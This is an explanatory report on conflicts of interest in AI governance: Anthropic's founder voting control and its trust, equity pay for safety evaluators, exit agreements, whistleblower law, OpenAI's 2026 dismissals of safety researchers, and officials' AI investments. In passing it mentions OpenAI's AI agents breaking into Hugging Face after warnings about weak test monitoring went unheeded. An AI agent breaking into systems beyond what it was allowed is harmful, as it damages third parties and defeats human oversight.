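Founder LLC's single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, so the founders could defeat a takeover offer in a shareholder vote even if every public shareholder wanted to accept it. Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so Amodei can't decide alone. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can decide. Each founder's ordinary shares carry about another 1.6 per cent of the votes, which brings the founders' combined total to roughly 61 per cent.

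The Class F share also lets the founders choose three of the seven directors, while the trust chooses the other four. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, if the trustees thought Anthropic was releasing models too quickly, they could not themselves dismiss Amodei or order the company to slow down. They would have to appoint four directors willing to do so, who could then outvote the other three.

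In early October the trust did not have a board majority in practice, because one of its four seats was vacant. The board was split evenly between the trust's three directors and three elected by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie. So the trust's directors could all have voted for a delay and still lost to Amodei, the chief executive.

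The founders' control has no fixed end date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules to mean that it ends when enough of them leave, and that the trust then effectively runs the company. If the remaining founders are deadlocked, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes. For example, if the others voted 60 to 40 in favour of a merger, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40 in favour.

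Early drafts of Anthropic's prospectus did not give the founders this power. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts and finds that the Class F share first appeared in a later amendment. The trust already had the right to elect most of the board, so the change mainly took power away from future public shareholders.

### Whether disinterested trustees can restrain the founders

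The trust's members have no financial reason to prefer an early release. Anthropic says that they own none of its stock and receive none of its profits, and that it pays them only for their service. The members include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined five days before the public filing (CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

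Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this independence lets the trustees balance the public's interests against shareholders'. Anthropic justifies the Class F share by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". If a safety delay cut the share price, investors could not vote the founders out. That is an advantage over an ordinary listed company, but it protects the founders only from other people's financial interests. Each founder still has about $20 billion at stake, and public shareholders could not remove the founders if they released a model too early in order to protect that stake.

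The trust is therefore the main outside check, and its critics have long doubted that it would work. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, and that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a large enough majority of investors could still terminate it. The trust agreement was still secret in early October, but Anthropic then had to publish it with the prospectus, which allowed critics to debate the actual text.

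Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares presumably exist partly to give them a say in such votes. An employee who joins a competitor loses these shares, which stops a rival from collecting votes but also takes the vote away from a safety researcher who leaves for another lab in protest.

Letting someone overrule the trustees makes sense because the trustees choose their own successors, so a bad group could otherwise stay in charge indefinitely. Employees also know more about the models than outside investors do, and probably care more about the mission. But the trust most needs to restrain the founders, and many employees own shares that could bias them too. OpenAI's staff helped to reverse Altman's dismissal even though they had no formal vote. Anthropic's staff could do something similar by lawful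 procedure.

The trustees' best protection may be that a fight with the founders would be public. A listed company has to announce a change of directors or an amendment to its charter within four business days. If the founders overruled the trustees to release a model, customers, regulators and journalists would soon learn that the founders had overridden the company's own safeguard. The founders might accept a month's delay to avoid that, but they would have much less reason to give way if the trustees wanted to stop a whole generation of models.

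This protection also depends on trustees being willing to challenge the founders. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Bernanke's reputation might make him hard to ignore, but the trustees would need enough technical knowledge, or good enough advice, to tell Amodei that his staff had misjudged a model. The trust can probably restrain the founders when the trustees are confident and the cost of delaying a release is moderate. It is least dependable when the evidence is ambiguous and a release is worth tens of billions of dollars, which is also when the founders' stakes are most likely to bias them.

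### The listing, and two comparisons

These arrangements did not deter investors. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had set earlier in the month, and raised $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that this was the largest stock-market listing on record, ahead of SpaceX's $75 billion in June. Six suppliers, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and Google's parent company, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price.

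Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering and gained over $3 billion on paper by the end of the day. They may have to wait up to a year before selling more, so next month's price matters less to them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message in which Amodei said that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. He also promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that models were safe, and because the promise is public, the trustees can hold him to it.

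SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public under the same disclosure rules, but power there is concentrated in Musk. He also runs Tesla, so he can be on both sides of a deal between the two companies, as Altman was with OpenAI and Helion. SpaceX has to disclose such a deal if it is worth more than $120,000 and Musk has a material interest in it. Other shareholders could then see that SpaceX might be overpaying Tesla, but they would have little chance of outvoting him. At Anthropic, a founder who wanted the company to buy from his own business would face six colleagues who each have about $20 billion to lose from bad deals.

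If OpenAI's postponed listing goes ahead, the related-party section of its prospectus should include the Helion contracts, because Altman owns about a third of Helion. It might leave out the $20 billion Cerebras contract, because he seems to own far less than 10 per cent of Cerebras, unless he and OpenAI's other insiders together own more than 10 per cent. Altman's request for SoftBank to invest in Helion is one of the clearest examples of how his two roles overlapped, but it would probably be missing as well, because OpenAI was not a party to that deal.

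### What a prospectus leaves out

Hardly any of Anthropic's staff have to disclose their holdings. The rules cover directors, senior executives, large shareholders and people selling shares in the offering, but not a researcher who decides whether to recheck a dangerous test result. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not in Financial Express' table, although Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that people often call him a co-founder. He is not a member of Founder LLC.

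The rules also focus on people's interests in the company and its deals. If an Anthropic director owned $50 million of shares in a power company that would benefit from a boom in data centres, the prospectus would not have to mention them unless Anthropic did business with that company. The shares might still affect the director's vote on a proposal to slow the industry down. To find that conflict, an investigator would need a full list of the director's investments.

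Finally, a prospectus is for investors, so it describes danger mostly as a threat to their money. Anthropic warns that its governance could lead to decisions that hurt the share price. The filing also covers political backlash, which *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) calls "Trump risk". Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the dangers of AI. If a model helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers, investors would want to know about lawsuits and lost customers, but securities law gives the patients no right to learn who approved the model's release or what that person stood to gain.

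## Equity pay for the staff who judge risk

Anthropic's prospectus shows that each founder owns about $20 billion of shares, but it gives no figures for the researchers who decide whether to repeat a worrying test. Labs also pay these researchers largely in equity. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, calls this an "extreme conflict of interest" because a lab's shares will probably fall if it stops building or releasing models. Nearly everyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose a lot of money by doing so.

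### What an adverse finding costs

Dana, a hypothetical evaluator, owns $4 million of her lab's shares. If she expects an adverse finding to delay the launch and cut the share price by 5 per cent, she expects to lose $200,000 (0.05 × $4 million) by reporting it.

She could lose more if she held options. If she had the right to buy $8 million of shares for $4 million, her profit would also be $4 million. But if the same finding cut the share price by 5 per cent, the shares would be worth $7.6 million and her profit would fall to $3.6 million, costing her $400,000.

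The table shows how other arrangements would change the sum for her $4 million of ordinary shares.

| Arrangement | What the finding costs Dana |
|---|---|
| Keeps all her shares | $200,000 |
| Gets future pay in cash but keeps the shares she has | $200,000 |
| Got cash instead of shares from the start | Nothing |
| Sells three-quarters of her shares before the test | $50,000 |
| Sells all of them before the test | Nothing |
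| Buys a hedge that repays 80 per cent of any fall | $40,000, plus the price of the hedge |
| Buys a hedge that repays 150 per cent of any fall | She gains $100,000, minus the price of the hedge |

Switching to cash pay would do little to change the incentives of evaluators who have worked at a lab for years, because they already hold shares. They would also have to sell those shares, and do so before seeing any evaluation results, since selling afterwards could be insider trading. An evaluator might resent a forced sale if the shares later doubled, so the lab might have to pay evaluators to agree to it.

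A hedge is a contract that pays Dana if the share price falls. It lets her keep her shares, but it has to be the right size, because too large a hedge would reward her for finding danger. Many listed companies forbid staff to hedge the company's shares, and few banks would offer a hedge on the shares of an unlisted lab.

Labs can afford to replace equity with cash if they do so only for evaluators. A commenter on the post estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large labs earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. By that estimate, replacing the equity of a thousand of them would cost about $600 million a year. Doing the same for 50 evaluators would cost about $28 million a year, a tiny fraction of Anthropic's cash reserves.

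### Whether shares make staff more careful

Another commenter objected that people who have already received their money no longer have a financial stake in how the future turns out. An evaluator with shares has a reason to protect the company's long-term reputation, because a disaster would hurt the share price far more than a delay would.

Dana's shares give her a financial reason to report a likely disaster, but not an unlikely one. Suppose a disaster would halve the value of her $4 million in shares, and her adverse finding would prevent it. If the chance of disaster is p, keeping quiet costs her p × $2 million on average, and speaking up costs her $200,000. The two costs are equal when p is 10 per cent, or 5 per cent if the disaster would make the shares worthless. Below those levels her shares give her a reason to keep quiet, although the public would surely want to hear about a 1 per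 cent chance of a disaster that could destroy the company. She also can't lose more than $4 million on the shares, however many people get hurt, and she may lose nothing if she can sell before the disaster.

The commenters suggested several ways to give evaluators a better stake in the future. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company or the world produced AI that safely and massively improved people's lives, though somebody would have to decide when that had happened. Another was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. A reply pointed out that this would exclude competent people who need an income. The prize would also be hard to award for a successful warning, because if Dana's report stops a release, nobody may ever find out whether the model was dangerous. A third suggestion, personal liability, resembles US banking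 law before the 1930s, which made bankers liable for some of the losses when their banks failed. Dana could then lose more than her shares, but she might also respond by failing every model.

The post quotes a different objection, which its author considers the strongest. If evaluators were completely incorruptible, equity would let them send a costly signal. Colleagues would take a warning from Dana more seriously if they knew it had cost her $200,000. The author replies that a company should act on an estimate of risk by rules it set beforehand, whatever the estimate cost the person who made it. The objector agrees and, despite not expecting labs to manage risk that well, still concludes that labs should pay evaluators in cash.

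The signal probably works better inside a company than outside it. Dana can tell her colleagues that the delay will hurt her as much as it hurts them. Outsiders often can't tell what is good for a lab's share price, and many already believe that labs warn about extinction to make their products sound impressive. They would have more reason to trust an evaluator who owned no shares.

### Dismissal, colleagues and executives

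Even on a cash salary, Dana may still be reluctant to report an adverse finding, because the lab can dismiss her. Suppose such a finding raises her chance of losing her job by 10 percentage points, and dismissal would cost her $800,000 in lower pay over the next two years. Her expected loss from dismissal is $80,000, which brings her total loss to $280,000 when added to the $200,000 fall in her shares. Paying her in cash instead of shares would remove the $200,000 loss but leave the $80,000. Replacing her equity with a very high salary would also make her job harder to give up. She would also need some protection from dismissal, such as a rule that her manager cannot end her contract without the approval of directors who own no shares.

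Her colleagues' shares would still matter. If a thousand of them owned $2 million each, a 5 per cent fall would cost them $100 million in total, and they might know whose report had caused it. One commenter would prefer that no technical or policy employee held equity tied to the company's profits, so that more people could assess risks without this distortion. The commenter conceded that this might be too expensive.

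Paying Dana in cash also does not affect the executives who read her report, who have more influence over risk decisions and own far more shares than she does. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in tests, months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to a congressional letter that draws on New York Times reporting and is described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Paying those two employees differently would not have helped, since they did report the problem.

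### Staff who know about the conflict and accept equity

A researcher who joined Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models raised the conflict of interest himself when he announced the move. A critic asked why he was taking equity anyway, when his own evaluation might one day suggest that further training was unsafe.

He agreed that the conflict was real and that it could bias him or give him interests different from the world's. But the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate much of it, and he also cared about his family, his security and his freedom to change careers. He would accept the shares for now and reconsider as his role changed. This is unusually candid, but by the time the decision matters, he may find the shares much harder to give up.

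He also asked what the general rule should be. If labs kept paying in equity, safety staff who felt obliged to refuse it would take a huge pay cut, while colleagues who make models more capable would not. Some good researchers would then choose to work on capabilities instead. Paying safety staff the same total in cash avoids this problem, but an employee can't arrange that alone.

A second Anthropic employee went further and said that his equity hardly affected his decisions. He said he couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Someone replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the medical studies that Hagendorff and Meding cite support this.

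His other arguments are better. He thought that friends, colleagues and status biased him far more than money did, and that the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco could matter ten times as much as equity. That may be true, but a lab can change how it pays people much more easily than who their friends are. He also pointed out that his colleagues' shares would fund many of the causes he cared about, so he would want the company to succeed even if he owned nothing. Paying someone like him in cash would remove his personal financial stake but leave most of his charitable reason for wanting the company to succeed.

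He had made a legally binding pledge to give half his equity to charity. Such pledges can increase the amount that depends on the share price, because Anthropic matches them, at three to one for relatively early employees. If Dana pledged $2 million of her shares on those terms and the lab matched the gift in shares, charities would be due $8 million and she would keep $2 million. A 5 per cent fall in the share price would cost her $100,000 and her chosen causes $400,000. If she cares about the causes as much as about her own money, the matched pledge makes her finding two and a half times as expensive as it was before.

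A contributor to the same forum estimates that more than half of the talent in AI safety works at frontier labs. He counts better researchers more heavily, so the estimate depends on his view of who is good. He argues that the labs' incentives largely explain the field's mood about how hard the problem is and how well the work is going. But the labs may also attract people who were already optimistic, in which case employment would not have changed their minds. Comparing what researchers wrote before they joined with what they wrote a few years later could test this.

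Many lab employees do say alarming things about AI. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, putting the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent. Jasmine Wang, also at OpenAI, was one of 1,386 people who signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab employees. However, it's easier to tell the public that AI in general is dangerous than to tell an employer that next month's model must not ship, and we can't tell from the petition how many others would have signed if they had owned no shares.

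### OpenAI's exit agreements

Companies can also use equity to keep former employees silent. In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity, meaning the shares they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain that these terms would have indefinitely barred them from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of facts that were already public.

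An adverse finding would cost Dana 5 per cent of the value of her $4 million in shares, or $200,000, though that percentage is a guess. Under OpenAI's terms, refusing to sign when she left would have put the full $4 million at risk, and she would have known that in advance.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that he had quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and that he said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the equity at nearly $2 million. His refusal proves that the terms didn't silence everyone, but it is weak evidence of how well they worked on the rest, because people who signed and kept quiet are hard to count. The law firm KKC,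 in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, says it represented anonymous whistleblowers who broke their agreements or refused their equity, though it has a professional interest in the subject.

The terms became public in May 2024. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce them. It later told US senators that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and had updated its documents. The senators had also asked whether it would give up any power to exclude critics from tender offers, the organised sales in which employees of a private company can turn their shares into cash. OpenAI repeated its promise about cancellation but did not answer that question. A former employee could therefore keep her shares and still worry about being unable to sell them. A stock-market listing removes most of this worry, because shareholders can sell to anyone once any lock-up ends.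 Anthropic's staff now have that protection, but OpenAI has postponed its listing.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. They said that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks the employees feared were not illegal.

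Cash pay would have made the exit terms much harder to impose, since a company can't easily take back salary an employee has already spent. The company could still offer a large severance payment in return for silence. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, lists severance agreements alongside non-disclosure agreements as discouraging AI employees from going to the government.

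### What whistleblower law covers

No single US law protects everyone who reports a danger at an AI company. The most relevant rules are these:

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, passed in 2025 | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate |
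| California's general rules | Employees | Violations of law | The government, the police, or people inside the company |
| Dodd-Frank Act (federal) | People who report securities violations | For example, lying to investors about an AI product | The SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill, still pending in November 2026) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | The government, or people inside the company |

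SB 53 was the first of these to deal with catastrophic AI risk directly. It forbids a lab to retaliate against a covered employee for a protected report, or to use a contract or policy to prevent one. The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, even if it turns out to be wrong. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models large developers* adds that large labs must provide an anonymous internal channel, and that employees who win a lawsuit can recover their lawyers' fees. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the lab must give monthly updates to the person who made an internal report and inform its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any whom the report accuses.

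The threshold is high. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. If Dana believed a model could help criminals shut down a hospital and seriously injure 30 patients, SB 53 would not protect her report unless the lab had broken the act or the damage might exceed $1 billion.

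It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. Dana does because her job is to assess risk, but an engineer who notices the same problem while fixing a server may not. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that all employees are protected when they report a breach of the act, but the section of the Labor Code on FindLaw mentions only covered employees, so others probably have to rely on California's general rules. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes to the bill, which matters because labs often hire outsiders to test their models.

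California's SB 53 now prohibits an exit agreement like OpenAI's if it stops a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general. But the law doesn't protect public criticism, so it would not by itself forbid the part of the agreement that kept people from speaking to journalists.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be broader. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring 50 casualties or a broken law. Similar wording has protected federal employees for decades, so courts know how to apply it. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest current proposal and support its ban on clauses that force employees to take future disputes to private arbitration. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill would not offer rewards, so an employee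 who risked $4 million of equity to report a danger would be protected but not compensated if the share price fell.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). States have had trouble passing their own protections. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill that would have let AI whistleblowers sue failed in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable".

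Until Congress acts, the Dodd-Frank Act may help in some cases. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that AI employees can use it when a listed or SEC-registered company breaks securities law in deploying or marketing its technology. An Anthropic evaluator who knew the prospectus misstated the results of a safety test might therefore be able to use Dodd-Frank. If the prospectus was accurate but the model was dangerous, she would need some other legal protection.

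### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, to unlock their personal phones. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says the company was looking for the source of a leak about the design of its models. Investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

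The researchers had been arguing that labs should not build models whose reasoning people can't read. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss a proposal on this with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had allowed to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it.

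OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as claiming "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had published. OpenAI told the Journal that the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

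The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A lab has good reasons to protect its designs, and Anthropic also doesn't let its staff tell METR about model architecture. Disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly what the further breach was, so nobody outside can assess the charge.

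Earlier cases add some suspicion. OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. But safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so an honest search for leaks would also lead to them more often.

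The dismissals can make other employees more cautious, whatever OpenAI's reasons were. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has a personal stake in the matter, but at least some employees probably did react that way after three colleagues lost their jobs without a public explanation. Paying the remaining employees in cash instead of equity would not remove this fear.

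Whistleblower law probably doesn't protect the three researchers. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as saying that California's protections cover reports to the government or within a company, but not to private groups or the press. He thinks they probably shouldn't cover private groups. That view has some merit, because a broad right would let employees hand trade secrets to anyone who claimed to work on safety. Casar and 19 other House Democrats have asked OpenAI what the researchers shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also want Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information.

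AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) proposes a compromise for the federal bill that would let employees go public if other routes had failed or were futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. That might help people like the two OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring went unheeded. It would do less for Korbak, who says he was doing his job, not whistleblowing. OpenAI could have said which rule he broke if it had already had the simpler measure he and the others asked for, clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups.

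## Government officials who hold AI investments

A US official who owns shares in an AI lab and takes part in a decision about the lab may be committing a crime, whereas the lab can lawfully let staff who own its shares judge whether its models are safe. The government can waive the ban on officials, as the White House did in 2025 for David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. Jay Clayton, who took over Sacks's AI work in October 2026, had already agreed to sell shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies as a condition of a different job.

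### The ban and its exceptions

Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" that they know will directly and predictably affect their own finances. The ban also covers the finances of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation they help to run, or anyone with whom they are discussing a job. Clayton summarises these rules in the ethics agreement that the Office of Government Ethics published.

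Suppose Elena works at the Commerce Department and owns $400,000 of shares in a chip maker. She may not help award that company a contract, which is a particular matter involving specific parties. She also may not help write an export rule for AI chips, which is a particular matter of "general applicability" because it affects a whole class of companies, including the chip maker. She could still work on a tax cut for all businesses, which is too broad to count as a particular matter.

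Elena can sell the shares, recuse herself or ask for a waiver. Regulations also exempt diversified mutual funds and small holdings of listed shares, up to $15,000 for a matter that involves specific companies. To grant a waiver, the official who appointed her has to find that her interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect her work. The regulations let that official compare the holding with her total wealth, so a waiver would be easier to get if she were rich. Her $400,000 would be 40 per cent of a $1 million fortune but less than 1 per cent of a $50 million one, though she would gain $40,000 in both cases if the shares rose by 10 per cent.

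Senior officials report their interests on a public form, the 278e. It covers outside jobs, assets worth more than $1,000, debts above $10,000, and the interests of spouses and dependent children. Officials give values in ranges, so a holding listed at $1 million to $5 million could be worth any amount between the two.

Special government employees are temporary experts. They may serve up to 130 days in any 365-day period, and any day on which they do more than trivial work counts toward the limit. According to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025), their ethics rules are more flexible because their service is short. For example, private employers may pay them for time they spend on government work. Section 208 still applies, so those who keep investments in the industry they advise on need a waiver.

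### David Sacks and his waivers

Sacks became an unpaid special government employee while continuing to work at Craft Ventures, the investment firm he co-founded. He sold his holdings in some technology companies, including Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Michigan Public (2025). He and Craft kept more than 400 investments in firms with ties to AI.

The White House counsel, David Warrington, signed Sacks's first waiver on 5 March 2025. The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver for His AI Crypto Czar* quotes it as covering "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". Those terms let Sacks help write rules for the whole crypto industry, but not work on a contract with a company he partly owned. A second waiver covered his AI holdings. Loizos, in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, dates it to June, while a New York Times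 investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), dates both waivers to March.

The reasoning was that Sacks had sold, or was selling, most of his crypto and AI assets, and that what remained was "not so substantial" as to influence his service. The statute sets this test, but it suits venture capitalists poorly because their many small stakes can all rise together. If a partner held 400 AI stakes worth $100,000 each, every stake would be minor beside a large fortune, but a federal policy that raised the value of AI startups by 10 per cent would earn him $4 million on a total of $40 million. Sacks worked on policies that broad. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* credits him with helping to drive the administration's AI policy, which included a December 2025 order to override state AI rules.

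Outsiders could not at first check the White House's figures. In a letter to the Office of Government Ethics, published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators complained that nobody outside could verify the facts the waiver relied on because Sacks's Form 278e was not public.

The Times later examined his filings and counted 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The filings described 438 of the investments as software or hardware, so searching for the word "AI" would have missed many of them. The Times also found that Sacks had given no date for some of his sales, according to BitDegree's *David Sacks Battles New York Times*. The dates matter because he could gain from any policy that raised an asset's price until he sold it. The Times counted the investments rather than adding up their value, and 449 small stakes in startups could be worth less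 than one large stake in Nvidia.

SpaceDaily reports that Sacks called the article an "anti-truth" hit job. Sam Altman responded by posting "I am grateful we have him". Altman's company has a great deal to gain from friendly AI policy, so his praise is weak evidence that the waivers were sound.

Kathleen Clark, who teaches government ethics law at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that Sacks's waivers were "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous, objective analysis. Part of the arrangement had a precedent. A list of waivers from The White House (2023) under President Biden includes one for Andrew Slavitt, a temporary Covid adviser in 2021. It allowed him to work on matters affecting several companies in which he had an interest, unless one of them was a party to the matter. Slavitt's waiver named three investment entities and covered the response to a pandemic, while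 Sacks's covered two industries in which he and his firm had hundreds of investments. That breadth is much harder to defend than the use of a waiver itself.

In September 2025, Warren and seven other members of Congress opened an inquiry into whether Sacks had exceeded the 130-day limit. Even a part-time adviser can easily exceed it, since working three days a week adds up to about 156 days a year. Outsiders would need to see Sacks's calendar to know whether he had.

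Exactly when he left is also unclear. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* says he resigned as AI and crypto adviser in March 2026. That month he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and a senior White House adviser told Fox Business that he "will always be" the president's "crypto and AI czar". In October he was still advising Trump on AI, according to AFP's report in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Craft Ventures' undated web page *David Sacks* lists him as a partner.

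Craft's investments are relevant to his charge that Dario Amodei's call for mandatory audits was "regulatory capture". He owns part of Replit, an AI coding startup, and of many other young companies that might have to pay to comply with such rules. Both men therefore had a financial interest in the positions they took, and Congress would still have to determine whether audits were worth what they would cost a small company.

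### What Clayton agreed to sell

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026. Clayton chaired the SEC in Trump's first term and later became the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The group includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official (KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*).

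Clayton's finances are much easier to examine than Sacks's, because the intelligence post required Senate approval and the Office of Government Ethics publishes nominees' reports and agreements. The table compares what he declared in June in his *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (Clayton, 2026) with what he agreed to do about it.

| Holding | Declared value | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Alphabet | $250,001 to $500,000 each | Sell |
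| Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom | $100,001 to $250,000 each | Sell |
| Meta | $50,001 to $100,000 | Sell |
| Tesla | $50,001 to $100,000 | Not on the list of sales |
| Micron, Super Micro Computer | $1,001 to $15,000 each | Not on the list of sales |
| Apollo Global Management | Two holdings of $1 million to $5 million each | Keep, and recuse himself |

His holdings in the seven companies in the first three rows were worth between $950,000 and $2.1 million. His shares in Apollo, an investment firm whose board he used to chair, were worth between $2 million and $10 million. Apollo has put billions of dollars into financing AI and digital infrastructure, according to Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*, so he may have kept a larger interest in AI than he agreed to sell. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Pick for Wall Street Prosecutor Will Keep Apollo Stock* (2025) reported that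 he had earlier planned to keep the shares as a prosecutor too.

Clayton promised to stay out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect Apollo. A federal loan guarantee for a data centre that Apollo was financing would clearly be such a matter. Advice to Trump on whether the country should slow AI down probably wouldn't be, although a slowdown would reduce demand for data centres and for the loans that pay for them. Clayton has publicly opposed a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on. Plenty of officials with no Apollo shares say the same, so we can infer little from his opposition about whether the shares influenced him.

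He also owns funds that track the S&P 500 share index, which includes Nvidia and most of the other companies in the table. If Nvidia made up 7 per cent of the index, someone with $3 million in such a fund would indirectly hold $210,000 of Nvidia shares. The law exempts these funds because a decision about one company barely changes their value. That reasoning is less convincing for AI policy, which can affect many of the largest companies in the index at once.

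The list of sales was written for an intelligence director, so it includes oil companies and arms makers. A list for the AI job might also have included Tesla, which develops self-driving software, and Super Micro, which makes servers for AI. Clayton would still have to recuse himself from matters directly affecting Tesla. His stake in Super Micro is small enough that the $15,000 exemption may apply.

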